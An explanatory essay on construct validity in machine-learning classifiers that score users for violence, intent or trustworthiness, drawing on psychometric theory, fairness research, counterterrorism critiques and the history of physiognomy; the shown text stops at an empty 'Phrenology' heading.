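# Detecting when an AI system's inferences about people rest on invalid constructs

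## Traits, labels and the ways an inference about a person can be invalid

Courts, employers, lenders and police forces often have to judge people on attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a defendant is dangerous, an applicant is honest or a borrower means to repay. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct because people have to infer it from signs. Dangerousness, ill intent and trustworthiness are constructs, but height usually isn't, since people can measure it directly. Many of these institutions now use machine-learning systems for part of this work. The systems take in data about a person, such as a form, a face or a series of chat messages, and return a score.

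A score can predict something very well without measuring the construct it is named after. Psychologists and designers of school tests have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Computer scientists took up the idea much later. It matters in practice for AI companies in particular because they run user-risk classifiers, automated systems that score a user, an account or a conversation for likely harm. The companies use these scores to decide whether to restrict accounts, ban people or report them to the police.

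### A classifier for users "likely to commit violence"

Suppose a chatbot company wants a classifier to flag users who are "likely to commit violence". A real developer would have to take much the same steps as this hypothetical one.

The company starts with a construct, the disposition some people have to hurt others. This is too vague to use, so its policy staff write a definition. A user counts as likely to commit violence if there is a serious chance that he or she will physically attack someone in the next twelve months. The company then needs a label, the recorded value that a model is trained to predict. Because nobody can see twelve months ahead, it pays contractors to read 100,000 conversations and mark each one "likely" or "not likely". The mark is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. Engineers then convert each conversation into features, which are numbers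 that represent the text. Training adjusts the model until its output, a score between 0 and 1, comes close to the contractors' marks. The final step is the action. If the score is 0.9 or above, the account goes to a reviewer, who can suspend it or call the police.

Most of these steps replace one thing with another. The definition replaces a disposition with an event, so it excludes a man who would attack if provoked but is never provoked. The label replaces the event with a stranger's guess. The features leave out whatever the user did not type. When the reviewer opens a file headed "likely to commit violence: 0.93", the heading uses words from the start of this chain to describe a number produced near its end.

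### What accuracy on held-out data shows

Developers usually judge a classifier on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. The company might hold out 20,000 of its 100,000 conversations and compare the model's flags with the contractors' marks on them.

A false positive is a flagged case whose label is negative, and a false negative is an unflagged case whose label is positive. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), defines the false positive rate as the share of all negatives that the classifier flags and the true positive rate as the share of all positives that it flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 can raise either rate but can't lower it. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, is a popular one-number summary.

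The AUC is also the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Hardt and Recht advise scepticism about the number. They draw two curves with the same area, but with the false positive rate below 10%, one classifier catches up to 80% of the positives and the other only 50%. A company that can tolerate few false alarms would care a great deal about that difference.

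A larger limit applies whichever metric is chosen, because all these numbers are calculated as if the labels were correct. A "positive" in the held-out set is a conversation that a contractor marked "likely", following the same instructions as the contractors who marked the rest. Suppose the contractors tend to mark anyone who swears at the chatbot. The model learns to look for swearing, its predictions match the held-out marks, and the AUC comes out at 0.95. This shows that the model can predict what the contractors will mark, but the AUC would be the same if no flagged user ever hit anybody.

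The result also does not automatically extend to people outside the sample. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from consumer lending, where disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. If the company had sent its contractors only conversations picked out by a keyword filter, its accuracy figure would hold for those conversations but perhaps not for others.

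A training procedure can produce many models with about the same error, and *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) shows that these models can measure systematically different things. For example, two thermometers with learned calibration might both pass their tests yet disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, so the disagreement would not be random noise. Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability, which means that models from the same training protocol should give equivalent readings of the same case. Low error on new data does not guarantee it, and neither does calibration (the match between predicted and actual frequencies) or robustness to changes in the data.

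The company could check stability by training its classifier ten times and comparing the ten lists of flagged users. Very different lists would mean that whether a user gets flagged depends on chance differences in training. If the lists match, the classifier could still be wrong, because all ten models learned from the same contractors and can share the same mistake.

### Three failures, and the separate problem of rarity

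The construct itself may be at fault. "Likely to commit violence" could cover a man who is planning a robbery, a teenager who fights when drunk, and a woman who would stab an abusive partner in self-defence. If these people have nothing in common that would let anyone predict one case from another, there is no single attribute to measure, and better labels will not help. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a small version of the problem. One person uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes the legitimacy of a construct from the validity of a measure relative to a construct, and attributes part of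 psychologists' long confusion over construct validity to mixing up the two.

In a label failure, the construct is sound but the label records something else. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests. Coston and colleagues point out that a model can therefore predict re-arrest accurately and still be quite inaccurate about crime.

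Jacobs and Wallach's other main case is American health care, where many models pick patients for extra support by predicting the cost of their care, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Black patients had cost the system much less than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this. In the running example, the contractors' marks may record how alarmed a reader feels, and contractors may agree only because the same things alarm them.

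Even when the construct and label are sound, the model may rely on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Suppose the company replaced its contractors' marks with court records, so that every positive case really did assault someone. If it could get such records from only one country, while its negatives came from everywhere, the model could score well by recognising that country's spelling and slang. The held-out data would have the same imbalance, so the model's accuracy on them would not reveal the shortcut.

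A shortcut is easily confused with a bad label because the same irrelevant feature can cause either. If the contractors themselves react to a dialect, a model that learns to use the dialect is predicting their marks correctly, so retraining it on more of their marks won't change anything. Shortcuts, bad labels and incoherent constructs need different remedies, and one system can need all of them. A shortcut calls for different data or training, a bad label for a new label, and an incoherent construct for splitting the target or dropping it.

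A valid score can still lead to bad decisions when the property it measures is rare. Suppose that the construct is coherent, the label is right, the model uses no shortcut and the score ranks users by their risk of violence. The base rate, the share of users who will attack someone, may still be so low that most flagged people are harmless, because a small error rate among the many harmless users produces more flags than the few true cases do. The share of flagged people who have the property is the positive predictive value, which Hardt and Recht call precision. When it is low, the score is still a valid measure, but it does not justify suspending or reporting everyone above the threshold.

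### Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations

The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that tried, between 1950 and 1954, to settle what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who were both members, wrote their 1955 paper to explain the concept, which was the committee's main innovation. The usual procedure was to pick a criterion, an independent outcome or measure, and correlate the test with it. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this when the criterion is what the tester cares about. For example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

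Whether prediction is enough to justify the violence classifier depends on what the company takes the score to mean. If the flag meant only "contractors would probably mark this conversation", the held-out test would fully support it. But the company treats the flag as a statement about the user and suspends people on that basis. According to Cronbach and Meehl, construct validation becomes necessary when a test is claimed to measure a quality for which no available criterion is fully adequate.

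Their worked example, an invented one, is a test called X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, the coefficient needs no interpretation. If somebody announces that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival reading appears at once, since X might measure academic ambition. So more evidence comes in:

- X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how far painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale.
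- Average scores fall in the expected order across four diagnosed groups, from anxiety patients at the top to psychopathic personalities at the bottom.
- X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values.

The near-zero results do as much work as the high ones, because they make the ambition reading hard to keep up.

A theory ties these findings together. Cronbach and Meehl call it a nomological network, a set of strict or statistical laws that link observable things to one another, constructs to observables, and constructs to other constructs. At least some of the laws must involve observables. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and an interpretation of a test is justified when the test's scores behave as the network predicts. For the violence classifier, a minimal network might predict higher scores among people with a history of assault than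 among people without one. It might also predict that a user's score does not change when they switch from English to Spanish or ask for help with a crime novel.

A score can also correlate too strongly with something it should be related to. Churchgoers should on average score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, but a perfect split would count against the scale, because the two groups' attitudes overlap. Similarly, a violence score that matched past convictions perfectly would record convictions rather than measure violence-proneness. Correlations with irrelevant things also limit a score's validity. If violence-proneness, as the company defines it, has nothing to do with swearing, and the score correlates .40 with a count of swear words, then at least 16% (.40 squared) of the score's reliable variation concerns something other than violence-proneness.

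One of Cronbach and Meehl's real cases shows how poorly a scale's name can describe what it measures. The "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, was based on hospital patients whom doctors had diagnosed as asocial and amoral. Later studies found raised scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, as the name would suggest, but also among professional actors. A company that used the scale to flag violent people would therefore also flag actors. Clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted the raised scores in both groups, and Cronbach and Meehl take these results as modest support for a rough theory of what it measures.

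When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was a poor test of it. A determined developer could use these explanations to keep defending a test, which Cronbach and Meehl try to limit by requiring new data for any revised test or theory. They are stricter with people who use tests than with people who invent them. Until good evidence is in, a user is not justified in basing "terminal decisions" on the test and may treat it at best as a source of suggestions to confirm by other means. Reporting someone to the police based on a score alone would break that rule.

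On this view, a measure based on flawed labels can still become valid. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, but they proved more consistent than touch and fitted better with other physical regularities, until nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Intelligence tests went through something similar with teachers' opinions. A violence classifier could in principle become better than the contractors who trained it, but its results would have to fit with independent evidence, as the thermometer's did, because agreement with the contractors can't show that it is better than they are.

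The framework's weak point is its dependence on theory. Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychology's networks are vague and incomplete, and that a construct with few known laws around it has a loose meaning. Violence-proneness as it appears in chatbot conversations is surely such a construct.

### Messick's six aspects

Over the following decades, test specialists tended to treat content, criterion and construct validity as separate kinds of validity, any one of which might be enough. In 1995 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued against this in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, which treats them all as parts of construct validity. He located validity in the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, so the same test can support one inference and not another. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

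Messick distinguishes six aspects of the evidence. Applied to the violence classifier, they raise these questions:

| Aspect | Question for the violence classifier |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the labelled conversations cover all the violence in the definition, domestic assault as well as threatened shootings? |
| Substantive | Do people who are heading towards violence write the things that raise the score, and does the model respond to those things? |
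| Structural | Does one number fit, or do planned and impulsive violence need separate scores? |
| Generalizability | Does 0.9 mean the same for a teenager, a novelist and someone writing in a second language? |
| External | Does the score rise with other evidence of violence and stay distinct from measures of, say, depression? |
| Consequential | Whom do the flags harm, and does the harm come from a fault in the measurement? |

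Messick also names two general threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure is too narrow, as when contractors look only for explicit threats and miss people who plan quietly. Construct-irrelevant variance means that a measure picks up unrelated things, such as the shortcut a model learns or the dialect a contractor reacts to. Messick holds that every assessment has both problems, so it is useful to estimate how much of each is present.

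Under the consequential aspect of Messick's account of validity, a harmful use counts against validity only when a flaw in the measurement causes the harm. The measurement is at fault if the classifier suspends more young men than old women because young men swear more. If the reason is that young men commit more assaults, any objection is a matter of social policy.

### How the framework reached machine learning

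Jacobs and Wallach introduced this theory to researchers who study fairness in computing. They observe that social scientists test the assumptions behind a measure, whereas computer scientists look mainly at prediction on held-out data and tend to treat a construct and its proxy as the same thing. They argue that many of the harms documented in the fairness literature come directly from mismatches between the two. Their evidence is the health-care and COMPAS cases. The health-care case is more persuasive because researchers could compare predicted costs with patients' actual health, but nobody has a comparable record of all the crimes that defendants commit.

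Jacobs and Wallach's version has seven aspects of validity. Four are close to ideas already described: content, convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same construct), discriminant validity (separation from measures of different constructs) and consequences. Face validity means only that the scores look plausible. Hypothesis validity means that they support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct. Of the seven, machine-learning developers are most likely to think they have covered predictive validity. Jacobs and Wallach define it as the power to predict relevant things that went into neither the model nor its label, and they say explicitly that it differs from prediction on held-out data. The violence classifier would therefore have to predict later assaults, not just contractors' marks on new conversations.

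They ask for reliability as well as validity. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of an unchanged case agree. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the swing alone is reason to doubt the score. They also go further than Messick on consequences, saying that nobody should use a measure where doing so would compromise values that people wish to uphold.

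*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied the framework to language models that grade other models' output. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) turns it into a protocol for social measures that researchers compute from text, requiring evidence that a measure tracks its construct rather than topic, style or length. Everyday practice seems to have changed less. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) found that data scientists relied heavily on predictive performance when choosing what to predict, though they also considered validity informally.

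*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) makes the fullest recent use of Cronbach and Meehl's network. It presents Chiron, a model that infers psychological traits from what people write. Its developers compared Chiron's scores with questionnaires the same writers had filled in. They also compared the correlations between 150 pairs of constructs, drawn from a set of 60, with published estimates. Finally, they altered the evidence in a text to suggest more or less of a trait and checked whether the score moved in the right direction, and whether it stayed the same after irrelevant changes.

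The violence classifier would be much harder to test this way. Decades of research show which correlations to expect for familiar psychological traits. Most people also have little reason to lie on a personality questionnaire, but someone planning an attack has every reason to. The company would also have to write down the correlations it expected before looking at any, which its staff could do only if they agreed on what sort of person they were trying to find.

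## Conceptual evidence: whether dangerousness, intent and trustworthiness name one thing

Before a company pays anyone to label conversations, a careful reading of the proposed target will usually show whether the word covers several different things or its definition lacks a detail. Finding this out early is much cheaper. Zhao's *Measuring the non-existent* describes what the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry calls data inertia: gathering data is expensive, so organisations adapt old measurements and later use them to check new ones. Once a company has 100,000 labelled conversations, its engineers will probably use them to judge the next classifier too, regardless of what the labels measure.

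### Dangerousness

Dangerousness entered American law with hardly any definition. Brooks points out that early statutes let the state confine mentally ill people who were "dangerous" or likely to "injure" or "harm" others. Psychiatrists and courts have since moved from yes-or-no judgements towards degrees of risk and graduated responses, a change Steadman describes in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*.

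But a probability has to be the probability of something. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* lists five dimensions of risk: nature, probability, severity, imminence and frequency. The Government of Canada's *Forensic psychology* gives assessors a template sentence with blanks for the risk factors, the behaviour, the period, the people at risk, and the type and severity of harm. The hypothetical chatbot company from the previous section defined its target as a serious chance that a user will physically attack someone in the next twelve months. This definition specifies the behaviour and the period, but it omits who is at risk and how badly they might be hurt, and it doesn't give a number for "serious chance".

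A score that leaves out severity can rank users very differently from one that includes it. Suppose one user has a 20% chance of shoving somebody this year, and another has a 0.2% chance of killing somebody. If the score is probability alone, the first user scores 100 times higher. If the company multiplies probability by severity, counting a shove as 1 and a killing as 100, both users score 0.2 for unrelated reasons. If a killing counts as 1,000, the second user scores ten times higher than the first. Research does not supply the right weights. According to the *Cumulative lifetime violence severity scale*, different studies have rated severity by how often violence happens, how bad the injuries are, how much harm an act could do, or whether there was a weapon.

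A general label of dangerousness also leaves out the situation. A man who would attack only his former wife, and only if she tried to move abroad with their children, may be very dangerous to her and no danger to anyone else. *The Role of Situational Factors in Child-to-Parent Abuse* notes that instruments for general violence seldom include situational factors explicitly, although some tools for predicting imminent violence in institutions do.

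Dangerousness also changes over time. *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation* borrows a distinction that Douglas and Skeem drew for violence, between risk status and risk state. Risk status is a person's risk compared with other people's, and it depends largely on lasting facts such as past behaviour. Risk state is the person's current risk compared with his or her own risk at other times. A man with a long record of assault can therefore have a high risk status while his current risk is low for him. *How dangerousness evolves after court-ordered compulsory psychiatric admission* found that 46.6% of participants met its threshold for danger to others at the start, and 17.2% did six months later. Treatment may well explain part of the fall, but a permanent label from the first assessment would have been wrong by then for most of the patients who met the threshold at the start. Another 19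 participants showed no danger to themselves or others at six months but did at twelve.

Forecasting violence may still be possible. A doctor's estimate of heart-attack risk combines smoking, blood pressure and family history, which have little in common, but the estimate is clear because a heart attack is a definite event. A company could likewise forecast a definite kind of assault without assuming that the users it flags share a trait. It would then have to stop describing them as a type of person. Because the right response to a drunken brawler is useless against a stalker, its reviewers would also need to know why each user scored highly.

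### Intent

Intent is easier to define than dangerousness but harder to observe. Someone who intends to hurt a person has decided to do it, not just wished for it, imagined it or feared losing control. A company can't fully avoid judging intent by predicting behaviour instead, because many words for behaviour include intent in their definitions. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, a protocol for a review of AI in psychiatric violence assessment, defines aggression as behaviour directed at another person with the intent to cause harm. Under that definition, a shove on a crowded platform is aggression only if the person meant to cause harm.

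A user might ask a chatbot how long police usually take to reach a rural school. The sender could be planning an attack, but could also be a novelist checking a plot, a researcher studying emergency services, or a parent furious that nobody came when she called. A classifier that reads only this message has to give all four the same score. If 10,000 people send it and five of them are planning an attack, the best possible score for everyone is 0.0005. More training won't improve on that, because the message doesn't contain the information needed to tell the senders apart.

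Context helps, at least with honest people. For example, a novelist's earlier messages may include a draft chapter. But someone planning harm can also claim to be writing a novel, and has more reason than the novelist to make the claim convincing, so context is least reliable in the cases the company cares about most.

A person's intent can also change while the record of it stays the same. Someone may type a threat in a rage on Monday and have no wish to carry it out by Tuesday, and someone who asks an idle question in March may form a plan in May. A flag on a conversation can at best describe the user's intent at that moment. If the company turns the flag into an account-level tag such as "ill-intentioned user", it treats a passing state as a trait without evidence that the state lasted.

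The most workable substitute is probably expressed intent, for example "the user states a plan to injure an identifiable person". Reviewers can check this against the text. It will miss anyone who doesn't state their plan and flag some people who are joking, but its name describes what the system detects.

### Trustworthiness, and the studies of honest children

Trust depends on who is trusting, whom they trust, and what they trust them with. A bank clerk who would never steal may gossip about customers' balances. An employee who leaks proof of fraud to a newspaper has been trustworthy towards the public but not towards her employer. A chemist may be trustworthy with information about toxins and still resell access to her account with an AI company. A general "trustworthiness score" identifies only the person being trusted, not who is trusting them or with what.

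In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested whether people who are honest in one situation are honest in others. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought nobody would know. In some tests the children marked their own schoolwork, reported their own results in athletic contests or handled loose coins. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May reported that honesty in one kind of test correlated only about .23, on average, with honesty in another, so a child who copied answers in class might well leave the coins alone. They concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

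Forty years later, the psychologist Walter Mischel considered their results alongside similar ones for other traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he noted that correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations were rarely much above .30, and concluded that the evidence did not support explaining behaviour by broad traits. This started the long "person-situation debate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, many psychologists no longer agreed with Mischel's side by the 1980s.

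The best reply to Mischel came from Seymour Epstein and others, who argued that one act is like one question in an exam and says little until it is averaged with more. A standard formula shows how much averaging can do. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates *r*, then averages over two separate sets of *k* comparable occasions correlate

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = .23, this gives .75 for ten occasions in each set and .86 for twenty. So a child's average honesty can be quite stable even though any two of his acts are only loosely related.

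Averaging improves predictions of a single act much less. Under the same assumptions, a ten-occasion average correlates only about .42 with what the child does on the eleventh occasion. Even with an unlimited number of earlier occasions, the correlation would reach only .48, the square root of .23. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, says both sides were right, because traits predict behaviour well over long periods but poorly at any given moment.

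An AI company usually wants to predict one act, such as a particular user misusing a particular tool. It may have thousands of messages from the user, but all of them were typed to a chatbot, so averaging them gives a stable picture only of how the user behaves in that situation. To learn how the user treats a colleague or an ex-partner, the company would need observations from those settings, which it doesn't have.

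Even when people behave consistently, a test named after a trait can miss the trait. In *How often do you cheat?* (2024), some participants stayed honest throughout a series of tasks and others cheated in every one. Yet the two groups scored about the same on Honesty-Humility, a questionnaire scale meant to measure, among other things, the temptation to break rules. One possible reason is that people answer such questions in ways that make them look good.

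### Yee's case against classifying terrorists

Some governments already apply machine learning to counterterrorism, where the target has all of these difficulties. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (Yee, 2025) makes three objections to systems that try to pick out terrorists from sources such as phone records and images, and to systems that forecast attacks.

The objection from construct legitimacy is that "terrorism" does not name a unified phenomenon. One review of more than 100 definitions found that they shared, at most, the production of violence. American authorities have arrested people as terrorists for intending to give medical aid to members of al-Qaeda, and a 2014 Saudi law extended the word to anyone calling for atheist thought. The definition also changes the data. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, state forces killed civilians in nearly twice as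 many recorded instances as other groups did, so a model of terrorism there depends heavily on whether states can count as terrorists. Yee adds that whether an act is terrorism always depends on the values of the person judging it as well as the facts.

Yee uses "criterion validity" to mean that a model's outputs fit with other accepted measures of the same thing. The paper contrasts a classifier that was 95% accurate with another model whose false positive rate reached 21%, although both used similar satellite data. This comparison is weak because the first model predicted what type of weapon attackers would use and the second predicted where attacks would happen, so their error rates can differ without contradicting each other. A better argument is that many such models rely on the Global Terrorism Database, in which the perpetrators of nearly half the attacks recorded for 2002 to 2019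 are unknown. A model of what terrorists are like can therefore learn only from those who were identified.

The objection from construct validity is that a model may not track its construct reliably, especially over time. In the 1790s "terrorism" meant the violence of the French revolutionary government, and a model trained on that usage would miss most attacks that people now call terrorism. In psychiatry, the *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* describes how a finding of violence risk became a way to get patients into hospital, which gave clinicians a reason to find it more readily. Meanwhile, pressure for shorter stays led the staff who managed discharges to accept more risk. "High risk" could therefore mean different things at admission and at discharge in the same hospital.

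Yee concludes that agencies should not use machine learning to find members of a general class of terrorists or to forecast attacks. Yee still accepts its use to recognise particular, known individuals, for instance by face or in intercepted calls, if there are enough data. That exception seems right, because recognising Osama bin Laden does not require a theory of terrorism. The system measures identity rather than the construct, and somebody has already decided by other means that the person is a terrorist. If that decision was wrong, even an excellent face-recognition system will lead the agency to someone who is not a terrorist.

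How far the argument extends to other targets depends on the objection. A developer can define a narrower event and predict that, even if people disagree about the word. Yee thinks this isn't enough for counterterrorism, mainly because several countries have to act on a shared definition, but allows that an agency working separately may use its own. A chatbot company with a single written policy is closer to that exception. To meet the legitimacy objection, the company mostly has to rename dangerousness and define the target more exactly. For trustworthiness, it has to specify what it is trusting the person to do.

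People largely agree on what it means to intend harm, but almost nobody has a record of who did, which resembles the problem of the unidentified attackers. A person can also intend harm without being dangerous. Yee mentions a man convicted over castor beans, supposedly for making the poison ricin, who was demonstrably incompetent. Drift is a problem for all three targets, and a company causes some of it whenever it rewrites its rules on misuse.

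Yee's narrow exception has a counterpart here. A system could check whether a new account belongs to someone the company has already banned. That question has a definite answer, and answering it doesn't require a theory of what makes someone a bad person.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Yee's first objection leads into an older dispute about whether a test can be valid when the attribute it is meant to measure may not exist. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that it can't. On its account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results, so correlation is not enough. If a violence score rises because contractors dislike swearing, it does not measure violence-proneness, even if people who swear commit more assaults.

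An assault next March can't cause a score today, so predicting the assault doesn't make the score a measurement of it. For the score to measure anything relevant about the user, some present condition has to produce both the messages and, later, the attack. A forecast may still be useful when nobody can name such a condition, but the company shouldn't present it as a discovery about what the user is like.

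Most official guidance takes the other side. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, describes validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. This follows Cronbach, Meehl and Messick. Zhao defends a version of this view with the example of a customer satisfaction survey. If acting on the survey raises profits as its makers promised, the survey has served its purpose, whether or not each customer has a definite quantity of satisfaction. Researchers can posit a real attribute later if that helps explain why several useful tests work.

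*The end of construct validity*, a 2009 paper by Borsboom and others, argues that the interpretation view has absurd results. Early chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. If validity is just the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, measures of phlogiston were valid until the theory collapsed and invalid afterwards. It is surely more natural to say that these measures never measured phlogiston, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

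Zhao offers a hypothetical counterexample from the education researcher Lorrie Shepard, in which students who hope to become doctors drop humanities for science courses to raise their scores on the MCAT, the American medical school admission test, and the test stops identifying the students who will do well. Zhao argues that if validity is a relation between a test and a real attribute, it is unclear how the students' choice of courses could have changed the test's validity. The causal view seems able to explain this. When people prepare differently, the causes of a high score can change, so a test can stop measuring aptitude even though aptitude still exists. A violence classifier would lose validity in the same way once people planning violence learned which phrases trigger it.

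The usual statistics can't settle whether an attribute exists. In three studies, the psychometrician Andrew Maul gave people deliberately meaningless questionnaire items, some of them about an invented thing called "gavagai". Sets of such items can have excellent psychometric properties (Arias et al., 2020, *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*). Respondents may have given "gavagai" a meaning of their own and answered consistently about that, in which case the items did measure something, though not anything Maul had defined. Either way, strong correlations among a developer's ten sub-scores for "malice" don't show that the sub-scores measure malice.

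Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the two positions as complementary, since one is about what validity is and the other is about how to find evidence for it. For user-risk classifiers, the choice matters most when a score is passed from one reader to another. If a company uses its score only to decide which conversations reviewers read first, it needs only evidence that the queue works better. If it tells the police that a user is dangerous, it has made a claim about a person, and the usefulness of the queue does not support that claim. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As Zhao recounts, the Court ruled against an employer's use of intelligence tests to select people for higher-level jobs, because such tests were supposed to judge people only as employees.

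### Validation that avoids theory

Developers who accept all this may still validate a classifier badly by checking only correlations. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) criticize research on well-being for this. They accept construct validation in principle, but argue that in practice researchers rely on statistics and avoid the theory.

Alexandrova and Haybron's main complaint is that "plausible correlation" is a very loose standard. The makers of a popular five-question scale of life satisfaction cited as support a correlation of .43 between its scores and interview-based ratings of how active 53 elderly people in Illinois remained and how far they directed their own learning. It is hard to know what figure would have counted against the scale. Alexandrova and Haybron imagine two measures of well-being, one more closely tied to money and the other to relationships.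 Both show the expected correlations, so both pass, although one of them may be wrong. Violence scores have the same problem. Anger, drinking, past arrests and unemployment all sound related to violence, so a score that correlated with any mixture of them would look plausible.

The same criticism applies to how the items in a measure are chosen. PANAS, a widely used 20-item mood questionnaire, asks people whether they feel "attentive", "alert" and "strong", but not whether they feel joy, sadness or anxiety. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it by factor analysis, a technique for finding items that vary together, so they never had to say which moods matter for a good life. An engineer who started with 500 features of chat messages and kept the ones that clustered could make the same mistake, keeping many insults and mentions of weapons but losing the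 rarer signs that someone is following a particular woman.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose that a measure should also have normative validity, meaning that it must reflect what is important about its construct. They admit that they haven't documented how often measures fail this requirement, and that philosophers disagree about what matters for well-being. A company's staff would disagree too, perhaps about whether threats against strangers should weigh more than threats against partners. Requiring them to write down their disagreement would still help, because otherwise the training data will determine the weighting without anyone noticing.

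### Questions to put to a proposed target

A developer can ask these questions before labelling starts. Each answer on the right is a reason to stop until someone changes the target.

| Question | Answer that should stop the project |
|---|---|
| What would have to happen, and by when, for a high score to be correct? | Nobody can say, or the policy staff give different answers. |
| What harm is it, to whom, and in what circumstances? | "Any harm to anyone." |
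| Would the same action suit everyone with a high score? | No, and the score doesn't come with the reasons for it. |
| Can people with and without the property send the same messages? | Yes, often, and the company has nothing else to go on. |
| How long does the property last? | Less time than the flag stays on the account. |
| If the target is trust, who is trusting the user with what? | "The user is trustworthy in general." |
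| What present condition of the user is supposed to raise the score? | None that anyone can name, but reports will still call the user dangerous. |
| Which result would show that the score doesn't measure the target? | No result would. |

The company's original wording, "likely to commit violence", fails the second question and probably several later ones. "States a plan to injure an identifiable person, in a conversation from the past week" would have a better chance, but it covers far fewer of the people the company is worried about. Reviewers would all be judging the same thing, though they may still disagree about what counts as a plan.

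## Historical evidence: how physiognomy, phrenology, handwriting analysis and the polygraph were tested

People have tried for centuries to read character from faces, skulls, handwriting and the pulse. These practices had educated followers, and some had instruments and large collections of data. Critics developed tests that exposed the practices' failures, and most of these tests are simple enough to run on a user-risk classifier.

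### Lavater's physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character from outward appearance, mainly the face. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces it back at least to ancient Mesopotamia. Its best-known modern champion was Johann Kaspar Lavater, an eighteenth-century Swiss clergyman, who taught that the morally better people are, the more handsome they are. He relied on intuition rather than measurement.

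The historian Sharrona Pearl, whose work Stark and Hutson (2022) draw on in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason for physiognomy's later popularity in Britain. People who had moved to the growing industrial cities met strangers all day, and physiognomy gave them rules for dealing with those strangers. Anyone could become an expert. Users also seldom found out when they were wrong, since somebody who avoided a man with a "bad" face never learned how he would have behaved.

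Nobody seems to have run a proper trial of Lavater's rules in his lifetime. The best criticism was an argument by the German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, which Andrews and colleagues quote at length. He wrote that academies had collected volumes of weather observations and still couldn't predict whether the sun would shine in two days, although the weather is much simpler than a human life. Chance also shapes faces, because an expression that wrinkles one person's skin may leave no mark on another's. Lichtenberg also questioned how a nose could be connected with a vice, and asked whether pressing a man's nose flat would make him take malicious pleasure in other people's misfortunes, if that was what a flat nose meant.

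These are good reasons for doubt, but a sign can be informative before anyone knows why. Francis Galton, the British statistician who founded eugenics, came closer to a test in the 1870s. He laid photographs of convicts over one another to bring out the features that criminals share. The blended faces looked more ordinary than the separate ones, as one would expect if the men had no distinctive features in common.

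Physiognomists had an old way to explain such failures. Cicero tells of Zopyrus, who read Socrates' face and said he was stupid and lustful. The others present laughed, but Socrates defended Zopyrus, saying he had been born with these vices and had overcome them by reason. If physiognomists can say that any good man with a bad face has mastered his nature, no face can count as evidence against their theory.

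### Phrenology

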